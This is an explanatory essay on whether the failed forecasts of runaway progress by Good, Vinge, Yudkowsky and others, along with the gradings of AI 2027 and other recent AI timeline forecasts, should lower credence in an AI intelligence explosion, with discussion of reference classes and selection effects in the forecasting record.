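# Whether past false alarms of runaway progress should lower credence in an AI intelligence explosion

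## What is the argument from past false alarms?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems that do AI research improve AI fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, well past human ability. Suppose an AI system finds a cheaper way to train AI systems. Its developer uses the method to train a more capable successor, which finds the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.

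For decades this was a matter of speculation. It has become a practical question with AI research automation, in which AI systems take over work on building better AI from human researchers and engineers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to automate most of this work within a few years, and think this could compress years of advances into months or less. The paper's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and two founders of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

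An old reply to such forecasts is that people have made them before. Runaway progress is technical or economic change that feeds on itself and keeps speeding up, with or without AI. For example, more people may have more ideas, and those ideas may in turn feed more people. A false alarm is a forecast of runaway progress whose date passed without it happening. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh quotes a 1993 prediction by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Vinge expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. His forecast became a false alarm when 2023 passed without runaway progress.

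The argument from past false alarms is that cases like Vinge's should lower people's credence in an AI intelligence explosion, that is, the probability they give to it happening. The argument has been around for some time. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had already encountered the view that AI is prone to repeated over-hype. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, likewise mention AI's reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises. Among the 25 researchers they interviewed, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

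Whether a forecast was a false alarm depends on what it predicted, and definitions of an intelligence explosion differ. Field and colleagues defined it for their interviewees as a process in which each AI builds a better AI, faster than the last time, leading to "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and, past some point, needing no human intervention. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, and computer chips improved that way for decades without runaway progress. Chan and colleagues require a dramatic acceleration compared with recent years. Ord adds that AI can improve AI without an explosion, because the loop may only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, or the gains may fizzle out.

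### Reference classes and the outside view

The argument uses a method from the psychology of forecasting. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken from the same point. Fox had also guessed around two years, but he recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book.

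The members' first guesses came from the inside view, which means estimating from the causes at work in the case itself. They knew how many chapters they had planned and how long the first two had taken. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means estimating from how similar past cases turned out. His reference class, the set of past cases compared with the new one, was the other curriculum teams.

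Kahneman cautions that the outside view gives a starting point, which the forecaster should then adjust for whatever is special about the case, and that it helps only if the reference class is a proper one. He also calls its near-perfect accuracy in his own case a fluke. Fox's reference class contained both successes and failures, so it yielded a failure rate and a range of years. A class made up entirely of false alarms yields no range of dates, and no believable success rate unless one accepts zero.

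### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises, and each of them is open to a different test.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| There is a class of past forecasts of runaway progress. | Is the remembered record a fair sample of the forecasts people made? |
| Every forecast in the class that has come due has failed. | Which forecasts have come due, and what happened? |
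| The forecast of an AI intelligence explosion belongs to the class. | What should one compare an AI intelligence explosion with, and would AI researchers remove whatever stopped earlier accelerations? |
| A run of failures in a class should lower credence in its next member. | How far should a run of misses move an estimate? |

Evidence about whether AI is already speeding up AI research is separate, inside-view evidence. It could outweigh the argument or add to it, even if all four premises hold.

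The argument relies on a class of past false alarms, and someone has to decide what belongs in it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, an initiative by Patrick Grady, collects dated forecasts of human-level AI, superintelligence, the technological singularity and the collapse of large parts of the labour market, according to The Living Library. These are different claims. A forecaster who expected machines to take most office jobs by 2025 was not necessarily predicting runaway progress, and the failure of that forecast is little evidence about whether AI research can speed itself up. Broadening the class adds more failed forecasts, but makes them less similar to the forecast of an intelligence explosion. This trade-off also affects the bluntest version of the argument, from the LessWrong author taw, who credited a broad class of such beliefs with a "0% success rate".

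Most of the dispute is over whether AI belongs in the same class as the past false alarms. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops, such as better computer chips powering better tools for designing chips. But they think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. Chip-design software left most of the job to engineers, whereas AI systems could replace people on a growing share of research tasks, so that each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. A sceptic can correctly answer that every forecaster has had some reason to think the new case was special, so the premise that AI belongs in the class needs an argument about causes as well as a list of earlier cases.

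The last premise is that the misses should lower credence, but it doesn't specify by how much. Two people can both accept it, one going from 30% to 28% and the other from 30% to 1%, and they will disagree about nearly everything that follows.

### Sixty years without an explosion

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis makes the argument forcefully in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He was responding to two other 2025 publications, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that both depend on an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and on that superintelligence being lethally at odds with human aims.

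He begins his case against the first link by writing that, sixty years after Good, the record contains "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. Experiments that set out to produce self-improvement gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Human teams conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. Performance followed smooth mathematical curves as computing power grew, without the upward bend a self-accelerating process would produce. Progress also became more expensive. By his figures, annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

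El Louadi answers the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by saying that such a long absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe. A Bayesian update revises credence in a claim in proportion to how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. El Louadi gives no starting or final credence, and he does not estimate how probable sixty years without an intelligence explosion would be if Good were right.

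That last omission matters most because Good's claim was conditional. He said an explosion would follow if a machine surpassed people at designing machines. For nearly all of the sixty years, no machine could do AI research at all, so nobody would have expected an explosion, whether or not they believed in Good's mechanism. Those years do count against anyone who thought such a machine would come early, including Good, who also predicted when it would arrive.

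The supporting evidence is uneven. El Louadi produced his smooth curve by using a known scaling formula to convert growth in computing power into expected performance, rather than by plotting measured results, so it would be smooth whatever AI systems contributed to research. Gains on MMLU shrank partly because scores cannot exceed 100% and the best models were already close to that. He also quotes a sweeping verdict on self-improvement from "McKenzie et al. (2025)", which is missing from his list of references. His observation that people still made the important design decisions is stronger, and it described the situation in 2025 reasonably well.

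El Louadi's evidence ends in November 2025, and he concedes that it does not rule out later acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but they judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion. El Louadi's count of zero therefore still held in September 2026, although his description of research as run by humans at every stage was becoming outdated.

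### Never, not soon, or not to be trusted

People who cite past false alarms draw three different conclusions from them: that an intelligence explosion will never happen, that it will not happen soon, and that today's forecasters do not deserve trust. They often switch between these conclusions without noticing.

Missed dates give the least support to the conclusion "never". The end of Vinge's thirty years refutes "by 2023" but is much weaker evidence against "by 2060". Concluding "never" requires a separate reason why the feedback loop of AI improving AI cannot run, such as research getting harder faster than AI researchers get better. The title of Walsh's paper, "The Singularity May Never Be Near", shows how easily "never" and "not soon" can be confused, since the paper itself argues that the singularity might not be close.

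*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) makes a related distinction between weak and stronger sceptics. Weak sceptics make long-term technology forecasts but dispute the rate of growth or the model behind it. Stronger sceptics, including the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make such forecasts meaningfully, or think that shorter-range ones deserve priority. The stronger doubt poses a problem for the argument from false alarms, because it also applies to the forecast that an intelligence explosion will never happen.

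El Louadi concludes "not soon," which fits the evidence better. If forecasters as a group keep setting dates too early, a reader has grounds for moving the next date back. How far to move it is a separate question, and "soon" could mean two years or twenty.

There is also separate evidence for distrusting forecasters. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s. They treated 95 as predictions of when AI would arrive and reduced each to a single median date. The experts contradicted one another widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. These were mostly forecasts of AI's arrival, not of runaway progress, but the same doubts about expertise apply to both.

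If a forecaster is uninformative, a reader should ignore the forecast and return to whatever credence the other evidence supports. A barometer stuck on "storm", for example, gives no reason to expect sunshine. Distrust justifies a credence below that level only if the forecasters err consistently in one direction. Muehlhauser studied whether earlier predictions contain patterns that people should now correct for.

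### Fears of trains, electricity and coffee

This argument is often confused with a looser one that treats past innovation as a guide to AI. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a panel at the DealBook Summit that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 recounts that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) has a section on arguments of this kind.

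These were fears of harm, not forecasts that a technology would improve itself at an ever faster rate. The comparison is shaky even as a history of predicted doom. Victorian doctors did speculate in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains might cause a hidden epidemic of "railway madness", and by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate compartment, but nobody seems to have proposed a way in which trains might end the world. Searches have also found no end-of-the-world fears about electricity, though they can hardly be exhaustive. New Yorkers in the 1880s feared the overhead wires because the wires were killing people, including the lineman John Feeks, who died among them in full public view.

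Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first popular belief in a technological apocalypse to the years just after the First World War, when writers across the West began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. If that is right, trains and electric light came too early to have inspired such a belief. Algon33 argues that some of the old doomsayers were right, and rulers had some reason to think coffee houses would breed revolution.

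A prediction belongs in the class if it claims that progress will feed on itself and keep speeding up, by some date, whether the forecaster fears or welcomes this. Some people look forward to runaway progress for the medical cures it might bring, while Vinge expected acceleration and the end of the human era. His prediction belongs in the class, but fears of railway madness do not, because they include no such claim about the rate of change.

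## Which forecasts of runaway progress have come due, and what happened?

The best-known forecasts that do make such a claim come from seven people: Henry Adams, an American historian who looked for mathematical laws in history; the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who published his forecast with two colleagues in the journal *Science*; Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI; the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity in a 2005 book; and Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser traced Good's forecasts to the original papers. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay, quotes two of Yudkowsky's forecasts and acknowledges choosing examples that had turned out badly.

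| Forecaster | Year | Predicted date | Claimed mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921, or 2025 if the current phase lasted a century longer | Each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the one before: 300 years, then about 17, then 4 | Failed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | 13 November 2026 | More people develop better technology, which supports more people | Failed |
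| Good | 1959 | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | A machine designs a better machine | Date failed, mechanism not tested |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | The same | Date failed, mechanism not tested |
| Good | 1965 | Probably by 2000 | The same | Date failed, mechanism not tested |
| Good | 1970 | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | The same | Date failed, mechanism not tested |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | About eight years after AI systems match human researchers | AI researchers double their own speed, each time in half the time | Not tested |
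| Vinge | 1993 | 2023, with an outer limit of 2030 | Superhuman intelligence creates still greater intelligence | 2023 failed, 2030 not yet due |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 for computers to match the brain, runaway progress about four years later | The same as Solomonoff's, with faster doublings | Date failed, mechanism not tested |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2010 | Nanotechnology arrives suddenly and destroys humanity | Failed |
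| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | An AI system improves itself past human level | Date failed, mechanism not tested |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Each generation of technology speeds up the next | Not yet due |

Some of these forecasts failed. Adams expected thought to reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921 or 2025, and it did not do so in either year. Von Foerster's equation gave an infinite population for November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. Solomonoff's forecast was conditional on machines that nobody has built, so the four decades since have not tested it. Kurzweil's date is still nineteen years away.

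Good's forecasts and Yudkowsky's two about AI each give a date for the machine and a claim about what would happen once it existed. The dates have passed, but the claims about what would follow are untested because, as with Solomonoff's, the machine does not exist yet.

Vinge's thirty-year deadline for greater-than-human intelligence has passed, but in the same essay he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. That wider window has four years left, so it is slightly early to call his forecast a failure.

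Solomonoff's arithmetic shows how a forecaster can predict infinite speed by a definite year. Suppose a community of AIs doing research takes four years to double its speed. Working twice as fast, it needs two years for the next doubling, then one year, then six months. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds 8, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight years. Yudkowsky started from two years instead of four and got a total of four years. The sums are correct, but they assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research, and neither man could test that assumption because he had no AIs that could do research.

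### Good's four dates

Good's forecasts are the closest precedent for today's, because he described the same feedback loop and repeatedly put dates on it. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. The guess was conditional on someone building one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He thought an explosion would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to work on designing a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million.

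By 1962 he thought the hard part of building an intelligent machine was matching the intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution spent billions of years on animals and only about a million on humans. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more than the lizard-level one, and a machine with the infant Newton's intelligence to cost only a little more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

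In 1965 I. J. Good offered only a probability, writing that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In 1970 he again gave a date, about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His 1962 forecast had put the machine sixteen years away and this one put it twenty-four years away, so his date had receded two years for every year that passed.

The timing was wrong in all four versions of his forecast. No ultraintelligent machine had been built by the end of 2004, the latest year in his widest range. The 1965 statement is the least serious miss, since someone who calls an event "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong almost half the time.

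Good's predicted route and price have not held up either, and he badly underestimated how hard the machine would be to build. AI developers reached advanced mathematics and programming without first building anything like a lizard. His highest estimate, $5 billion in 1962, is worth roughly $50 billion today, and by El Louadi's figures the AI industry was on course to spend five times that on research in 2025 alone.

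The 1965 version of Good's conditional claim remains untested, because nobody has built a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. The 1959 version required only a machine "good enough" to put to work on designing a better one, and AI companies now use their models to help design the next ones. If by "good enough" he meant merely useful for that work, he was wrong, because AI systems have been useful for it for some time without an explosion. But his remark that people would hand "all the problems of science and technology" over to the machines suggests that he meant able to do the work without people, and that claim has yet to be tested.

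Yudkowsky's failed forecasts were stronger evidence against the theory behind them. In 2001 he expected his own small team at the Singularity Institute to build the decisive AI system, and the institute set out to create a new programming language, Flare, for the purpose. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* also recounts his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario there, a few programmers in a basement find some deep insights and write an AI system that can reprogram itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

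AI has since advanced through enormous quantities of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected. So Yudkowsky was wrong about who would build advanced AI, what they would need, and when they would build it. The essay acknowledges that a fuller survey of his predictions would make his record look better. Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. That forecast was not about progress feeding on itself, and it is in the table mainly because critics cite it.

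### AI 2027 and its gradings

Like Good, forecasters since 2020 have mostly been wrong about when the machine would arrive, though no longer always by being too early. *AI 2027*, the scenario El Louadi criticised, is the most closely graded of the forecasts of fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025. In it, a leading company fully automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The forecast is not due until then, but it gives figures for the preceding years so that others could check them.

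Even at the time, the year in the title was earlier than the team's median forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the date he thought equally likely to prove too early or too late) had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other members of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

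In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each measured quantity with the path they had predicted for it, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their largest errors were in software. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix real faults in software projects, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI systems were also speeding up AI research by less than the AI 2027 scenario required. OpenAI's annualised revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

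At 65% of the predicted pace, the progression from automated programming to superintelligence, which was predicted to take a year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure averages very different things. The blog Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, whereas the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. This objection is serious because an intelligence explosion consists of that speed-up, and a scenario could predict data-centre construction correctly while being wrong about the feedback loop.

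The authors have regraded the scenario repeatedly, and their own dates have moved with the results.

| Time | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | The authors' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Full automation of programming: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | No new grading | The same milestone: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| July 2026 | About 75% of the pace, on preliminary figures | No new forecast |
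| August 2026 | 70% to 90% of the pace | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 (all the authors) |

The April change comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The group made the change mainly because AI systems had improved at programming faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. The July figure comes from a note that Lifland and Kokotajlo added to their February post.

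In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported some clear misses alongside the higher pace. The scenario predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team judged that this had not happened. Their largest numerical error was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including their poor forecasts of mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise from 65% comes from a change in what they counted.

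The November reversal followed a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, the speed-up from AI had reached a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites a similar calculation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who matches the current speed-up to around March 2027 in the scenario. Both calculations start from the same METR report, so the second adds little independent support.

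The quantity that was furthest behind in the winter was thus ahead by the autumn. The reversal partly reflects real change in the AI systems and partly reflects how hard the quantity is to measure. The February grading had attributed the shortfall mainly to an overestimate of the speed-up at the starting point, in early 2025. The grade could change again before the forecast comes due, so it was too early in spring 2026 to cite the 65% as proof that the scenario was failing, and it is too early now to cite the five months as proof that it is succeeding.

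Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier forecast of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 is also unresolved. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard written two years after his essay of the same name, marks it as pending and leaves open his prediction that models would do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Even the most generous estimate of AI revenue, about $60 billion a year, was well below his sketch of about $100 billion. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast, by contrast, proved slightly too low.

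Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025, which also erred in both directions. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

### Forecasts that were too slow

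The most influential slow forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a human-level AI system, using biological comparisons such as the processing done by a human brain or by all animals throughout evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had brought the date forward to 2040.

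In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander traced the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her estimates of company spending and computing power per dollar were close, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the figure turned out to be about 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year makes training not quite four times as efficient, while 200% a year makes it 243 times as efficient.

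Astral Codex Ten calls her conclusion "twenty years too late". AI that matches people across the board has not arrived, so this judgment compares her date with the dates other forecasters now give. The 2050s might still look reasonable if progress stalled tomorrow. The figure for algorithms is more clearly wrong, because people have measured what happened.

Critics disagree about whether one bad number explains the failure. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* blames the method. It notes that nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, and takes this as a sign that the method had lost touch with how intelligence arises. In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten post, one reader wondered whether social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, so that a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led to an adjustment elsewhere. The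 reply was that Cotra had little room to choose because she had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available. The reader countered that she did have room, since her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of them a simple increase in that estimate.

Social pressure may lead forecasters to give later dates than they believe, so that they sound sensible. This matters for the argument from false alarms because forecasters are usually accused of the opposite, hyping progress with early dates to attract attention. Either motive is hard to prove from a forecast alone.

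A smaller and much shorter-lived example is a METR researcher's forecast, made on 14 January 2026, of how long a software task AI models would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR measures this by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and the researcher guessed 24, with a range of roughly 15 to 40.

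Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), the researcher called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate did not refute the forecast of 24 hours, but progress had been faster than expected, since a model had covered much of the distance with ten months to go. The revised guess could prove as wrong as the first, and the estimate itself was uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running short of tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

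*AI 2027* looked too fast in February, and the same forecasters published updated models of AI progress in August 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive of these models gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's November report. If that inference holds, the updated models were too slow.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same weeks. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was persuaded by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize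 problem, among the most famous open problems in the subject. He argues that AI research benefits from the same persistent search through combinations of known ideas, and depends less on new theory than mathematics does.

Patel's change of mind is weaker evidence than a failed prediction, because nothing has yet shown that the earlier view was wrong. It does show that well-informed people have recently been surprised by speed as well as by delay. They also still disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a late November debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

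### The sceptics' record

If failed forecasts count against the people who expect runaway progress, they should also count against those who expect progress to stop. Few people have scored the sceptics' forecasts, but the programmer Dan Luu has scored those of the writer Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across.

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu had ChatGPT compile a list of Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then checked them against the original posts. He left out unfalsifiable claims and claims that were almost bound to come true, such as the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money. He concluded that Zitron was generally wrong about both finance and technology.

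In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta a dying company and said Google and Microsoft were among the firms that no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and Google and Microsoft also grew quickly. Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. He also repeatedly said in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve much further, for fundamental reasons.

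Luu is scathing about Zitron. He also expects his own post to contain errors, and a reader has already corrected at least one. Zitron is only one sceptic, and Luu chose him for his prominence, so his record is a poor guide to sceptics in general. But Zitron's individual failed predictions are easy to check, and he is on record as having made them confidently.

Luu had also reviewed a group of well-known futurists earlier and found that both their predictions and their reasoning were mostly wrong. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy on one set of predictions, but Luu counted 7% for the same set. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted unbounded human lifespans by 2011. Luu thinks Kurzweil, who forecasts endless progress, makes the same mistake as the man who forecasts none. When the forecast fails, each renews it with a later date.

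Zitron's and Kurzweil's errors do not cancel out. AI kept improving after Zitron said it would stop, but that is compatible with ordinary rapid progress as well as with an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's failed forecasts on other subjects are a reason to trust him less, but they do not establish what will happen by 2045.

### Counting the misses

Ten of the twelve forecasts in the table have at least one date that has passed. Of the other two, Kurzweil's date has not arrived and Solomonoff set no calendar year. Three of the ten were not about AI: Adams's was about phases of thought, von Foerster's about population and Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology.

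The remaining seven forecasts predicted an intelligence explosion, or the machine that was supposed to start one, and were wrong. They are Good's four, Vinge's thirty-year forecast, and Yudkowsky's forecasts of 1996 and 2001. Good's four are successive versions of one estimate. A sceptic can therefore claim seven misses by counting forecasts, but only three by counting forecasters. *AI 2027* comes due at the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's window closes in 2029 and a separate window of Vinge's closes in 2030, so none of these counts as a miss yet.

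In all seven misses, the forecast date passed before anyone had built an AI system that could do AI research without people. The misses are therefore evidence about when an intelligence explosion might come, but they provide almost none about what would happen once such a system existed.

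## Is the remembered record a fair sample?

Those seven misses come from three people famous enough for others to have gone through their old writings, so they are not a random sample. Such a list is open to selection effects, distortions that arise because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded, remembered or cited. Selection could make forecasters look worse than they were if people repeat their errors and forget their successes, or better if forecasters advertise their successes and keep quiet about the rest.

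### Famous quotations

The most quotable forecast of an intelligence explosion may be a fabrication. In November 1970, *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, an experimental robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. If Minsky said this, it is a better example of a false alarm than anything Good wrote, because it puts both the machine and the explosion before 1980.

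Minsky vehemently denied the quotation at the time, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to doubt Darrach. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without guidance from Earth, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

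None of this proves that Minsky was misquoted. He had an obvious motive to disown the forecast, and although he later claimed to have held a more cautious view, the earliest evidence of it that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981. But a quotation from such a careless reporter is poor evidence, yet it has entered the scholarly literature. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites Darrach's article as its example of a claim that AI is just around the corner.

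Even without the quotation, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation", which was wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation". But this forecast was only about AI's arrival, not about whether progress would then feed on itself.

Another often-quoted prediction comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read the surrounding passage and found that Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as handling rough physical surroundings, solving some kinds of unstructured problem and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

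The context only partly excuses Simon's prediction. Comparative advantage depends on what each party would otherwise be doing, so people could keep some jobs even if machines outdid them at every one. Simon's technical claim still covered "any work", and it was wrong in 1980. But he was describing an economy in which people and machines share the work, which is not a forecast of runaway progress.

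People also misremember whole periods. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement about AI in the early 1980s, which is commonly counted as one of the field's repeated cycles of hype, was mainly about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. The database he used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. Senior AI researchers were meanwhile warning one another about inflated expectations, and introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984. Investors who lost money on expert systems had misjudged a product, so their losses are weak evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research.

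### Who makes forecasts

Most early publications on AI did not say when anything would happen. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about timing. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read print faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a more eminent scientist than Simon or Minsky, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever arose.

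The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, was the field's best early sceptic. He attacked its then-current methods in a 1965 report, which Muehlhauser expected to find weak but judged largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared Dreyfus with the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, AI's founding event. By all reasonable measures the scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters, but they were wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus was prescient. A record that consists only of Simon and Minsky therefore omits people who were right, such as Dreyfus.

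Armstrong and Sotala tried to build their database from a literature search rather than from memory. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did the search, which covered work since 1950, for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave dates. Experts made 62 of the dated predictions and non-experts made 33. Armstrong assigned each dated prediction a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's date if a forecast combined several experts' opinions. If the forecaster had in mind an AI somewhat below or above human level, he used the date unchanged.

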